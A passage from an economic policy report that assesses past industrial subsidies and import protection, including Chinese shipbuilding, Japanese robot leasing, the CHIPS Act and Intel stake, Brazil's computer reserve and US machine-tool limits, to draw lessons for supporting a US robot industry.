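China's support for shipbuilding raised output just as clearly, but at a much higher cost. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) estimate in *Industrial Policy Implementation* that the government spent 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) on this support between 2006 and 2013. The industry's total revenue in those years was about 1,360 billion yuan.

#### How to find a hidden subsidy

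Trade agreements prohibit many such subsidies, so no government publishes a reliable total. Barwick and colleagues infer the amounts from how 420 shipyards in China, Japan and South Korea behaved from 1998 to 2014. They can estimate a yard's costs from its output because a profit-maximising yard takes orders until building one more ton costs as much as the extra revenue it brings.

Suppose a small yard can sell any number of ships at a price of 100, and its nth ship costs 60 + 2n to build (invented figures). It builds 20 ships, because the next would cost more than 100. A few years later the price is the same, but the yard builds 27. The 27th ship should have cost 114, so something must have lowered its cost by 14. In the model, that difference counts as a subsidy if steel prices, equipment, location and the yard's order book cannot explain it.

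This method puts production subsidies at 14–18% of the price of a ship in 2006–08 and lower after that. A similar method gives estimates for investment and entry. Yards invested more than their expected profits justified, which implies that the government covered 27% of the cost of new equipment at first and 46% from 2009. So many new yards opened that the government must have covered 51–64% of the cost of entry, depending on the province.

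This method's weakness is that it also counts anything else that made Chinese yards cheaper after 2006 as a subsidy. Barwick and colleagues get similar estimates of production subsidies when they use Japanese and Korean yards as a comparison group, and when they leave out new yards that might have had better technology. The estimate for entry subsidies, 431 billion of the 624 billion yuan, is less certain, and part of it reflects faster licensing, which costs a government little.

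#### Who gained

China's shipbuilding programme raised the country's share of the world market from 29% to 42%. About 70% of the extra Chinese output replaced rivals' sales rather than adding to the number of ships in the world. South Korea's share fell from 48% to 39% and Japan's from 23% to 20%. Ships also became cheaper, which saved the world's shipowners 290 billion yuan, but few of those owners were Chinese.

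For every 100 yuan of subsidy, Chinese shipbuilders' lifetime profits rose by only 18 yuan, or 24 if Chinese shipowners' savings count too. Most of the rest went on the high costs of inefficient yards and on cheaper ships for foreigners. The model can also simulate other versions of the programme:

| Version of the programme | Gain in lifetime profits per 100 yuan |
|---|---|
| All three subsidies, as in reality | 18 |
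| Entry subsidies only | 32 |
| Production subsidies only | 50 |
| Investment subsidies only | 74 |
| Production and investment subsidies, only in the 2006–08 boom | 38 |
| The same amount, only in the 2009–13 slump | 70 |
| Production and investment subsidies for all yards after 2013 | 37 |
| The same subsidies for the 56 most profitable yards only | 71 |

Entry subsidies were the least effective single instrument because they attracted small, high-cost shipyards that would not otherwise have opened. Less than half of entry subsidies went to yards of above-average efficiency, compared with 82% of production subsidies. New yards were also idle more often than older ones, and an idle yard still has to pay for its land, managers and maintenance. The number of active yards in China fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020.

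Shipbuilding subsidies worked better in a slump because they put idle capacity to use, whereas yards in a boom could expand only at high cost. China paid out 90% of the money during the boom of 2006–08. When the government later listed firms to favour, it included only 31 of the 56 yards that rank highest in the model, and it tended to choose state-owned yards.

No version in the table returns 100 yuan. A better design would have greatly reduced the loss, but profits alone would still not have justified the programme. The simulations run to 2050, so the exact returns depend on long-range assumptions, but those assumptions would have to be very wrong for the actual programme to be profitable.

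#### Benefits outside the industry

Barwick and colleagues find little support for the usual economic arguments for China's shipbuilding subsidies. Shipyards' production costs did not fall with experience, probably because the technology was mature. Profit margins were too thin for China to gain much by taking profits from rivals. The subsidies also supported few jobs for their cost. A million dollars of production subsidy supported about 51 jobs for a year, including those at suppliers, or almost $20,000 per job in a country where average income was far lower.

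Cheaper shipping is a better argument for the subsidies. The extra ships reduced freight rates by about 6% for bulk cargo and 2% for containers, and raised China's trade by an estimated $144 billion a year, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. But $144 billion is the value of the goods, most of which cost nearly as much to make as buyers paid, so the economic gain was much smaller.

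China's trade was worth about $2.9 trillion a year. If shipping costs 5% of the value of goods (an assumption), a 2 to 6% fall in freight rates would save roughly $3 billion to $9 billion a year, shared between China and its trading partners. The programme lost about $9 billion a year, after counting the 18% that came back as profit. Cheaper shipping could have covered a good part of that loss, especially as ships last for decades, but covering all of it would require generous assumptions.

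China's navy may also have benefited. Thirteen state-owned yards build both commercial and military ships, and their naval deliveries rose several-fold, though the data are thin and China might have expanded its navy anyway. A government that subsidises shipyards to get warships, or robot makers to keep munitions plants running in a war, would not judge the programme by those firms' profits.

### Robot programmes in Japan and China

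#### Japan around 1980

Japan's best-known measures to support robots were small. In 1980 robot makers and insurance companies set up the Japan Robot Leasing Company, with cheap loans from the state-owned Japan Development Bank. It rented robots to small and medium-sized firms that were reluctant to buy them. Public lenders also offered small firms low-interest loans for robots that could take over dangerous work, and buyers could write off part of the price early for tax purposes.

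The leasing company signed contracts worth roughly ¥1 billion in its first year, when Japan's robot production was about ¥78 billion. Production nearly quadrupled by 1985, but leases on that scale cannot have directly caused much of the growth. Japan's robot industry was already well established when the leasing began. Kawasaki had been making robots since 1969 under licence from the American company Unimation, and Japan's car and electronics companies were eager customers.

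The scheme may have mattered more as a demonstration, since a small firm could rent one robot and find out at low risk whether it wanted more. This effect is hard to separate from the general boom. Richard Beason and David Weinstein found in 1996 that Japanese industries with more government support did not develop faster than others between 1955 and 1990. Japan also supported declining industries, so this comparison has the selection problem in reverse and may understate the effect of support.

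A lease subsidy is still attractive for a country that wants more robots in its factories, because it helps makers without raising the price for buyers and costs little if it fails. But it builds a domestic industry only if the leased robots come from domestic makers, as they did in Japan.

#### China since 2015

China's programme is much larger. Its 2015 industrial strategy, Made in China 2025, covered robots along with chips, aircraft and other advanced products. The targets for robots came from a roadmap that accompanied the strategy and from a five-year plan issued in 2016. The market shares for 2020 and 2024 come from the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026):

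| Target for Chinese brands | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% of the home market by 2020 | 30% in 2020, 57% in 2024 |
| 70% of the home market by 2025 | 55% in 2025 |
| 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020 | About 50,000 sold in China in 2020 |

China missed every target in the table, but its companies still advanced considerably. China was already making about a quarter of its robots when the programme began, so the domestic share can hardly have risen in the first five years, before almost doubling in the next four. That delay may mean that subsidies take years to work, but after 2020 demand for robots also shifted towards makers of electric cars, batteries and solar panels, which were building factories quickly and were willing to try Chinese brands. Without a comparison group, market shares cannot show how much of the rise the programme caused.

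Firm-level studies of Chinese subsidies are discouraging. *Picking Winners?* (2022), by Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren, examined companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018. Subsidies tended to go to less productive firms, and recipients had slower productivity growth afterwards. Even subsidies for research or new equipment did not raise productivity growth. In a separate paper on Made in China 2025, Branstetter and Li found little sign that the strategy had improved productivity, patenting or profits.

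These studies cover listed companies in general, not just robot makers, and they miss start-ups. They also cannot detect benefits that spread to a firm's customers or competitors. But they give strong reason not to infer from China's market share that its subsidies made firms more efficient, since a company can gain share simply by having the state cover its losses.

Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* also finds mixed results. China achieved many of its industrial policy aims, such as lower dependence on imports and a strong position in electric cars, but still has gaps in high-end chips and aircraft. Firms that start receiving support rarely stop receiving it, while profits have fallen and private investment has weakened. The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese companies, wrote the preface, which emphasises the threat from China. The finding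 that profits fell is more telling because it runs against that emphasis.

### The CHIPS Act and the stake in Intel

The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the US government $39 billion to support chip factories and offered companies a 25% tax credit on their investments in these factories. A law passed in July 2025 raised the credit to 35% for projects that start construction by the end of 2026.

By January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed final awards worth more than $30 billion, but it released the money only as companies reached agreed milestones. TSMC had received $1.5 billion of its $6.6 billion by the end of 2024, and Intel $2.2 billion of its $7.9 billion a month later. The tax credit has no ceiling. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost $24 billion, but Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington research centre, estimated in 2024 that it could cost more than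 $85 billion. His estimate predates the credit's increase to 35%.

| Factory | Progress |
|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (first factory) | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Intel, Arizona (Fab 52) | Production of its most advanced chips since 2025 |
| Texas Instruments, Sherman, Texas | Production of older types of chip since December 2025 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Opening postponed from 2024 to 2026 |
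| Intel, Ohio (first factory) | Opening postponed from 2025 to 2030 or 2031 |

Some of these projects have become much more expensive. Samsung announced its Texas factory at $17 billion, but by 2023 the expected cost was over $25 billion. The expected cost of Intel's first two Ohio factories rose from $20 billion to about $28 billion. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion to $165 billion, mostly because it now intends to build many more factories.

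The United States made almost none of the world's most advanced processor chips in 2022, and the Commerce Department set a goal of 20% by 2030. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the companies that receive the subsidies, forecast in 2024 that the share would reach 28% by 2032. TSMC expects to have about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips in Arizona once the whole site is complete. Two US factories now make advanced chips, which is a real change from 2022, but their output is still far below 20% of the world total.

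It is also uncertain how much of this the Act caused. TSMC chose Arizona two years before the law passed, although it was already counting on government support. The AI boom then gave chipmakers a strong reason to expand everywhere. There is no obvious comparison group, because Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union were also subsidising chip factories. The Act probably led companies to build more in the United States than they otherwise would have, but nobody can yet say at what cost per factory.

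#### From grants to shares

In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's remaining support into a 9.9% stake in the company, paying $8.9 billion at $20.47 a share. The money came from $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

The government's decision to take shares in Intel looked good financially at first. The shares ended 2025 at about $37, which made the stake worth around $16 billion. If the government was going to pay Intel anyway, taxpayers were better off getting shares in return. But the profit came largely at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, and a higher share price does not mean that the country makes more chips.

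The new agreement also removed most of the milestones Intel had to reach before being paid. The government thereby gave up its best means of making the company build what it had promised, and the Ohio factory is still years away. As a large shareholder, the government may also find it harder to refuse Intel more money if the company gets into trouble.

### What the better results have in common

Support for investment by capable firms did better than support for new entrants. Investment subsidies gave the highest return of any instrument in Chinese shipbuilding, and Korea relied mainly on loans for investment. A robot programme that gave every city a reason to start its own humanoid company would repeat the most expensive part of the shipbuilding programme. The advantage of backing capable firms is less clear in a young industry, where nobody knows yet which firms are capable and some of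 the best may not exist yet.

Temporary support also did better than permanent support. Korea's drive lasted less than seven years, although it ended only because Park died. In the shipbuilding model, permanent production and investment subsidies return 47 yuan for every 100 spent, temporary ones return 55, and temporary ones limited to efficient yards return 75. The best duration in the model is three to five years. A shorter programme leaves yards too little time to invest, while a longer one keeps weak yards in business. Support for gearbox or magnet plants would need to last longer, since some take three to five years to open.

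Governments in the successful East Asian cases often tied support to performance, such as exports, and withdrew it from firms that fell short. Exports are a useful test because foreign customers have no reason to buy a bad product out of loyalty. The misallocation among Korea's plants shows that it did this imperfectly. China's choice of shipyards was little better than picking half of them at random from a list of good yards.

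Juhász and colleagues argue that governments don't need to pick winners consistently as long as they can stop supporting the losers. The US Department of Energy backed loans to Solyndra, a solar cell maker that went bankrupt, and to Tesla, which might have failed without the money. One success of that size can pay for many failures. The real mistake with Solyndra was to keep supporting it long after its prospects had become hopeless.

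All of these lessons come from a selected sample. Economists study South Korea because it became rich, and fewer people write about programmes that produced nothing. Suppose 20 countries each subsidise an industry, the subsidies have no effect, and each industry has an independent 10% chance of booming for some other reason (invented figures). The chance that at least one subsidised industry booms is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

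Lane's comparison within Korea shows that Korea's industrial drive had a real effect there, but not how often a similar programme would work elsewhere. Europe, Japan, South Korea and China all tried to create world leaders in shipbuilding, and Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024), in *Industrial Policy*, describe the results as mixed, sometimes even when judged by growth alone. Korea had a military threat that kept its government focused and a proven Japanese model to copy. A country that wants to lead in humanoids has no such model, because nobody has yet built a large, profitable industry around them.

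## What past import protection achieved

A government that protects a new industry from imports usually promises to remove the barriers once the industry can compete, a policy economists call infant-industry protection. Some protected industries never become competitive, which is obvious when protection ends. Others do, but their customers pay more in higher prices than the success is worth. This is harder to detect because those higher prices don't appear in any budget.

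### French cotton spinning under Napoleon's blockade

In 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, early machines for making cotton yarn, and France had about 900. The French state had been paying for British machines and mechanics, but French machine-spun yarn still cost at least twice as much as British yarn in the early 1800s. In 1806 Napoleon tried to close the European continent to British goods.

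The blockade worked much better in the north of France than in the south. British yarn that used to cross the Channel now came by long detours, often through Gibraltar, Malta or Spain, which raised the cost of transport from London far more for northern France than for much of the south. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) uses this difference as a natural experiment. It identifies the ports in use from shipping records, then calculates the cheapest route from London to each French district. On average, that route grew from the equivalent of 379 kilometres over land to 1,055.

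The basic equation is

S(i,t) = a(i) + d(t) + γ × ln D(i,t)

where S is the number of mechanical spindles per thousand people in district i in year t, and D is the effective distance to London. The term a(i) accounts for lasting advantages of a district, such as a good river, and d(t) for changes that affected the whole empire. The estimate of γ is about 33, so a district whose effective distance doubled gained 33 × ln 2, or roughly 23 spindles per thousand people, more than one whose distance stayed the same. The empire as a whole went from 380,000 spindles in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812.

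The war changed much else in these years, but wool spinning and leather tanning, which depended less on British trade, did not shift towards the same districts. Cotton spinning had not been growing faster in those districts before the blockade, after Juhász accounts for each district's proximity to large cities.

The growth lasted. Each extra spindle that a district had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three more by 1840 and five or six by 1887. French spinning as a whole grew almost fivefold over the same period, so the protected districts roughly kept their head start. Much of the southern industry disappeared. These long-run figures are less certain than the wartime ones because they rely on a fairly weak statistical link. In the version published in 2018, Juhász finds that the protected districts also had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the century,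 but not later.

Temporary protection can therefore change where an industry is located for generations. The study does not establish whether France as a whole gained, because it compares districts with one another, and some of the north's growth may have come at the expense of southern spinners, many of whom went bankrupt. France also kept tariffs and other barriers against British cotton after 1815, so its spinners did not face open competition at home. They did compete abroad, and France went from a net importer of cotton goods to a net exporter. By 1828, cotton goods made up 7.5% of its exports.

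Nobody has compared those gains with what buyers lost. Weavers in one northern district had to pay two to three times the price of yarn in London before the blockade. Early mills lost out too. According to Juhász and colleagues, many of them chose poor factory layouts, and later mills learned from their mistakes. A production subsidy could have rewarded this learning spillover without making yarn more expensive.

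France also had mills, skilled workers and copies of the British machines before the blockade began. Juhász warns that protection is a blunt tool where such foundations are missing. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2017), Juhász added that the argument for protection works only for countries behind the technological frontier, and that US steelmakers could hardly claim they had lacked a chance to learn. By that standard, protecting American makers of planetary roller screws would be easier to defend than protecting American makers of robot software, who are already strong.

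### Brazil's reserved computer market

From 1977 until the early 1990s, Brazil tried to build an independent computer industry by reserving its home market for Brazilian firms. Foreign companies could make large mainframes there but not microcomputers. Local firms copied several kinds of American computers at first, and later mostly the IBM PC.

Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, collected newspaper price lists for 513 Brazilian microcomputer models. They estimated how much each feature, such as memory or a hard disk, added to the price, and then worked out what a machine with the same features would have cost in the United States.

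In 1984 the Brazilian machine cost 87% more than the American one. Brazilian computers improved quickly after that, but so did American ones. A Brazilian buyer in 1985 got about the same value for money as an American buyer had in mid-1981, and by 1990 this lag had grown to more than five years.

The loss to buyers follows from this formula:

loss = spending × k × (1 + e × k / 2)

Here k is the fraction by which the foreign price is lower, and e measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Luzio and Greenstein set e at 1.5, an estimate from US data. As an invented example, suppose a company spends $1 million on computers that cost 20% less abroad. It overpays by $200,000 and loses another $30,000 in value because it would have bought more at the lower price.

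In the version they published in 1995, Luzio and Greenstein estimated the loss for the whole legal market at almost 20% of what Brazilians spent on domestic microcomputers. Their 1993 draft estimated it at a third, so the exact size is uncertain. Both figures are probably too low because they leave out the work that businesses could have done with better computers.

Large companies and public agencies bore most of this cost. Small buyers could turn to smugglers, who by one estimate supplied 65% of the market by 1991, but banks and ministries were too easy to raid. Exporters also complained. Brazil's rules covered more than computers, and carmakers and other users of computer-controlled machine tools thought the rules held back productivity.

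Protection hurt the computer makers themselves, because the law made them buy local components at two to five times the world price. A US robot maker would have the same problem if tariffs or domestic-content rules forced it to use expensive American gearboxes.

President Fernando Collor, who took office in 1990, promised to open Brazil's computer market by the end of 1992. Domestic firms cut their prices sharply and dropped their least efficient products. Adjusted for quality and inflation, prices in Brazilian currency had been falling by 6.6% a quarter, and now fell by 9.4%. Firms selling off stock at a loss may explain some of the faster fall, but it also suggests that they could have charged less all along. Several firms declined rapidly. Many engineers lost their jobs, and others ended up selling computers for joint ventures with foreign companies.

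Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, takes a more favourable view, because the policy drew Brazilian investors into computing and built up technical skills. But those skills did not produce a computer that foreigners wanted to buy. Batista (2010), in *The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil*, compares the electronics industry's exports with those of other emerging economies and judges the record dreadful.

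### US limits on Japanese and Taiwanese machine tools

The closest precedent for the current US debate on robots began in 1983, when American machine-tool makers asked for protection under Section 232, the same law that President Trump used for robots in October 2026. They argued that the country could not make weapons without its own machine tools. In December 1986 Japan and Taiwan agreed to limit their exports to the United States for five years.

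The limits covered lathes, milling machines and machining centres, which are computer-controlled cutting machines that change their own tools. Japan also limited its exports of machines that punch and shear metal. Each limit was a share of the expected US market, and some were generous, such as the 57% Japan was allowed for computer-controlled lathes. The US government asked nine other countries not to replace Japan's exports with their own, and it supported research by American toolmakers.

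Imports fell sharply, although not from everywhere. Dinopoulos and Kreinin (1991), in *The U.S. VER on Machine Tools*, report these numbers of restricted machines:

| Imports from | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8,927 | 5,408 |
| Taiwan | 6,614 | 3,788 |
| United Kingdom | 1,994 | 2,660 |
| All countries | 25,158 | 18,682 |

Congress's auditors, in GAO's *Revitalizing the U.S. Machine Tool Industry* (1990), compared the share of each market that American producers won with the share the plan intended:

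| Machine | US share in 1986 | US share in 1988 | Intended share in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-controlled lathes | 13% | 24% | 20% |
| Other lathes | 5% | 9% | 22% |
| Machining centres | 16% | 33% | 37% |
| Milling machines | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Computer-controlled punching and shearing machines | 42% | 61% | 65% |
| Other punching and shearing machines | 58% | 66% | 62% |

Across all six markets, the US share rose by 6 percentage points, worth about $130 million a year. The limits probably did not cause all of this increase, because the dollar fell steeply against the yen after 1985 and made Japanese machines more expensive anyway.

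Enforcement was also loose. GAO found that Japan and Taiwan shipped about $146 million worth of machines over their limits between 1986 and 1988. The Commerce Department counted far fewer excess Japanese machines, but it kept such poor records that the auditors could not check its figures. Much of the increase in British imports came from an American company that had a strike at its US plant and brought in machines from its British subsidiary.

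#### Prices and Japanese factories in America

Dinopoulos and Kreinin estimate that the limits added $11,000 to the average price of an American machine tool in 1987, when it was about $65,000, and nothing in 1988. Japanese and Taiwanese exporters also raised their prices, which gave them up to $120 million in 1987. With a tariff, that money could have gone to the US Treasury.

The price estimates are rough. They come from comparing actual prices with prices predicted from labour costs, and the economist Kala Krishna objected that this method ignores shifts in demand. If the effect did disappear within a year, Japanese investment is a likely reason. Japanese companies added 21 plants in the United States from 1986 to 1988, and their share of the industry's jobs rose from 2.2% in 1985 to 7% in 1987.

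Those plants were a success for a government that wants machine tools made on its own soil, but they were less welcome to some American firms. John Nicholl, president of Dynapath Systems in Detroit, complained in a letter now in the Bush Library (1991) that this "perverse protection" was strengthening Japan's Fanuc and Mitsubishi at the expense of small American companies.

#### After the limits

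The import limits were planned for five years but lasted seven. In December 1991 the White House decided to phase out the limits on computer-controlled machines over two years, according to a statement held by the Bush Library. IndustryWeek's *Machine Tool Rule Could Limit Steel Imports* reports that the last limits ended in 1993.

The U.S. machine-tool industry survived but did not regain its position. At the start of the 1980s, the United States was the world's largest producer of machine tools. Finegold, Brendley and colleagues (1994), in *The Decline of the U.S. Machine-Tool Industry*, report that by the end of the decade it made less than half as much as Japan or Germany. They describe a recovery in the early 1990s that was far too small to win back the lost market.

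Imports were only part of the industry's trouble. Alexander (1990), in *Adaptation to Change in the U.S. Machine Tool Industry*, also points to a long decline in American demand and to recession. Limiting imports could not bring back customers who had stopped buying machines. About two-thirds of the nearly 1,300 firms also had fewer than 20 employees, and few firms that small could afford to develop the next generation of controls.

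### Memory chips in Japan and the United States

#### Japan's protected home market

In the 1970s, American chipmakers found it very hard to sell in Japan, even after the Japanese government lifted its formal import limits. By the early 1980s, Japan was a leading exporter of memory chips. *Market Access and International Competition* (1986), by Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman, simulates one generation of memory chips to examine whether the closed market made Japan's export success possible.

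The mechanism depends on learning by doing. Suppose two equally good firms, one Japanese and one American, can each sell in both home markets, and each market buys 100 chips (invented figures). With open trade they split both markets, and each makes 100 chips. If Japan reserves its own market for the Japanese firm, that firm makes 150 chips and the American one makes 50. If costs fall 20% each time cumulative output doubles, the Japanese firm's threefold lead in experience makes its next chip 30% cheaper to produce than its rival's, so protection at home helps it undercut the American firm in export markets too.

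In Baldwin and Krugman's simulation, Japanese firms would not have become exporters of these chips without protection. But Japan as a whole would have been better off with open trade, because protection raised prices for Japanese chip buyers and the profits from exports were too small to make up for this.

The result is suggestive at best. Baldwin and Krugman fitted their model to one product and made assumptions about how firms compete that nobody could test directly. Juhász points out that such studies also cannot account for how governments choose industries, which may be ones that would have succeeded anyway. If chipmakers learn as much from foreign firms as from other domestic ones, as Irwin and Klenow later found, a closed market gives a smaller advantage than the example implies.

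#### The 1986 agreement

By the mid-1980s, Japanese competition had driven most American producers out of the memory chip business. Intel, which had started as a memory company, left it in 1985. The United States threatened tariffs, and in 1986 Japan agreed to limit its chip exports to the United States and other countries, and to buy more foreign chips. When the US government decided that Japan had not kept its promises, it put tariffs on Japanese computers and televisions.

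The US-Japan semiconductor agreement steadied chip prices, as American chipmakers had wanted, according to *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024). But its price floor also let Japanese firms, which made most memory chips, earn more on each one, and let newcomers enter at a profit. South Korea's share of US chip imports rose from 6% in 1987 to 16% in 1999. South Korean companies also had cheap government credit, so the agreement was only one reason for their rise.

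American computer makers paid more for memory and sometimes could not get enough. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes trade barriers, argued at the time that this made them less competitive. That is plausible, since a computer maker in a country with cheaper chips would have had an advantage.

The effect on American chipmakers is disputed, partly because they later did so well. Bown and Wang list the ten largest chip companies by revenue, which I group here by country:

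| Home of the company | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Japan | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Europe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Micron was the only one of the seven American companies in 2020 that mainly made memory. The agreement may have helped it survive, since it was one of the few American firms still making memory chips in 1986. Most of the others succeeded with processors or by designing chips for other companies to manufacture, and higher memory prices helped them little.

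The agreement's opening of Japan's market probably helped American firms more. The target was a 20% foreign share of that market by 1992, and foreign companies reached it at the end of that year. Unlike the price floor, access to Japan's market gave American chipmakers new customers without raising costs for American computer makers.

### US restrictions on Chinese drones

US restrictions on drones made by the Chinese company DJI have come in stages, starting with government buyers. In 2019 Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones, and in 2023 it extended the ban to other federal agencies. In December 2025 the FCC stopped approving new foreign-made drones and their main parts. As with mobile robots, models already approved could stay on sale.

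The cost of restricting Chinese drones fell first on public agencies. The Interior Department, which uses drones to map land and fight fires, grounded its fleet of about 800 in 2020 because nearly all were made in China or had Chinese parts. According to an internal memo reported in the press, the replacements on the Pentagon's approved list cost 8 to 14 times as much and could do only about a fifth of the department's work. Those replacements were early models designed for soldiers, so American drones today would probably compare better. Florida made its police and fire departments give up Chinese drones in 2023. Estimates of the replacement cost reached $200 million, and the state set aside $25 million to help.

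Private buyers in the United States could still choose DJI, but the range sold there began to fall behind the company's range elsewhere. In 2025 DJI launched its flagship Mavic 4 Pro in most of the world but did not officially sell it in the United States.

The best-known American drone maker, Skydio, has won contracts with the US Army and many police forces. But in 2023 it stopped selling drones to consumers, the market where DJI had gained its scale. Restrictions on public purchasing gave Skydio customers who would pay high prices but would not buy millions of drones. By 2024, five years of restrictions on DJI had not created a supply chain that could do without China. That year China imposed sanctions on Skydio and cut off its batteries, and the company had to limit customers to one battery per drone.

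American drone output will probably grow quickly, but that will be weak evidence for import protection. In late 2025 the Pentagon started a programme of about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by the end of 2027. Orders on that scale would increase production whether or not civilians could buy new DJI drones. Civilian drones would provide better evidence, because the FCC's ban affects that market and military orders do not. If American firms start selling cheap survey and camera drones once DJI's approved models become outdated, the case for a ban would be much stronger.

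### Why the results differed

| Protected industry | Home market | Competition inside it | Access to foreign technology | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cotton spinning | Large | Many new mills and smuggled yarn | Copied machines and British engineers | None, ended by military defeat |
| Brazilian computers | Small | About ten main firms and smugglers | Copied designs, but expensive parts | None until 1990 |
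| Japanese memory chips | Large | Several large firms | Licences from American firms | None |
| US machine tools | Large | Over 1,000 firms, and Japanese plants | Open | Five years, extended to seven |
| US memory chips after 1986 | Large | Very few American firms | Already at or near the frontier | Five years, then renewed |
| US drones | Large, but only public buyers at first | Several firms | Limits on Chinese parts | None |

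A large home market seems to help, but it is not enough. Brazilian firms never made more than about 183,000 legal microcomputers in a year and sold almost all of them at home. The ten main producers averaged at most about 15,000 each, far too few to match American costs. A closed US market for humanoids would currently be even smaller. The US market for machine tools was among the largest in the world, yet the US industry still fell behind.

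Competition inside a protected market limits what buyers pay. Japanese-owned plants apparently held down machine tool prices in the United States within two years. In Brazil, smuggled computers held down prices only for small buyers, and firms cut prices much faster when the government threatened to let everyone import. Foreign-owned factories could also limit robot prices if the rules let them use enough imported parts to get started.

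The evidence on technology is less consistent. Expensive local components hurt Brazil's computer makers, but French spinners paid far more than the British for raw cotton and still expanded. The French could make their own machines, which were simple and cheap, whereas a Brazilian computer firm could not make its own processor. An American robot maker that lacks magnets or grinding machines is in a similar position to the Brazilian firm.

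Juhász and colleagues describe another mixed case, from the late nineteenth century. North American shipyards with more protection from British competition switched from wood to metal ships, but there is little sign that they became competitive abroad.

None of these cases properly tests a credible end date, because no government both set one in advance and kept to it. Napoleon's spinners could not lobby to extend the blockade, which may be one reason their case looks better than the others. American toolmakers could, and they got an extension. Micron later requested and received duties on South Korean and Taiwanese memory chips too. Britain, however, ended its limits on Japanese machine tools in June 1989, after a minister concluded from a second annual review that there was no case for continuing them (Hansard, *Inter-industry agreements*, 1989). A yearly review at least makes officials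 justify each extension, whereas a fixed date is easy to postpone.

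## Combining the measures and deciding when to stop

A new plant needs money and customers, and an import restriction can provide the customers. Lenders may then accept a smaller state guarantee. But the restriction can make the plant's equipment more expensive, lead the rival to withhold materials, or leave the plant's owner with little reason to improve.

A tariff can also pay for a subsidy. In the earlier market for $40,000 robots, domestic makers needed an extra $10,000 per robot to double their output to 8,000, and any tariff and subsidy that add up to $10,000 would provide it. A tariff of about $2,050, or 5%, would raise enough to fund a subsidy of $7,950. This combination would waste about $21 million, compared with $45 million for the full tariff. Factories would install about 1,000 fewer robots instead of 5,000 fewer. The tariff can be this low because imports outnumber domestic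 robots by almost four to one. If domestic makers caught up, tariff revenue would shrink while the total subsidy grew.

Combining a tariff with a grant works badly when the tariff covers the plant's own equipment. Suppose a gearbox plant costs $100 million, including $60 million of imported machines, and the government gives it a $30 million grant. A 25% tariff on the machines adds $15 million in costs, cancelling half the grant. A Section 232 tariff on robots and machinery could easily have this effect. When the White House lowered some machinery tariffs in June 2026, it said that recent circumstances had affected the industries that use the equipment.

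A company may also get tariff relief in return for investing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described such a plan for chips in September, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Companies that produce in the United States would pay no duty, and those that don't build there should expect one. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, cites analysts who warn that this could distort investment and raise costs. The warning serves China's interests but is reasonable. The exemption also benefits a company only while its competitors pay the tariff, so every company that builds a plant to earn it gains a reason to lobby against ending the tariff.

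### Restricting imports before or after the plants open

Suppose a country uses 100,000 gearboxes a year, and new domestic plants will make 20,000 in the fourth year and 50,000 in the fifth (invented figures). If the government limits imports to 50,000 a year immediately, robot makers will be short a total of 180,000 gearboxes over the first four years. If it waits and limits imports to 80,000 in the fourth year and 50,000 in the fifth, there will be no shortage, and the domestic plants can still sell everything they make.

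The import limit should take effect when enough capacity has passed customers' tests, because a fixed date would cause a shortage if a plant opened late. Investors must also believe that the limit will come, and they are more likely to believe it if the limit is written into law. A tariff imposed by the president alone is less dependable. The Supreme Court overturned much of President Trump's earlier tariff system in 2026, according to 凤凰网.

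US policy on imports has partly followed this gradual approach. In January 2026 the president ordered 180 days of talks on processed critical minerals before deciding on tariffs, according to Thompson Hine's *No Section 232 tariff now on processed critical minerals* (2026). He immediately set a 25% tariff on chips, but only for a narrow group of products (Morgan Lewis' *Section 232 investigations prompt trade negotiation* (2026)), and exempted chips for US data centres. The robot proclamation also starts with talks. Fanuc, Yaskawa and Teradyne Robotics have already announced investments in US production, 商傳媒 reports, though they may have had reasons other than the threat of a tariff.

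Export controls need the opposite approach, because a rival that expects them will stock up, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory. The government should quietly agree on the control with other supplier countries and stockpile whatever the rival might withhold in return. The United States should therefore have magnets in storage before it announces another control on chips.

### Purchase commitments and price floors

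An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a future product at a set price if it meets a specified standard. The head of AUVSI, a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles and robots, has urged Congress to use such commitments for US-made robots, alongside production tax credits and loan guarantees, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Congress may be building a new incentive framework for domestic robotics manufacturing* (2026).

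In the gearbox example, the government could promise to buy 20,000 a year at $1,400 each and resell them to robot makers at $1,000. This would cost $8 million a year, the same as a production subsidy, and nothing if the plant failed to deliver. Unlike a subsidy, the promise removes the plant's risk of finding no buyers, so a bank could lend against the contract.

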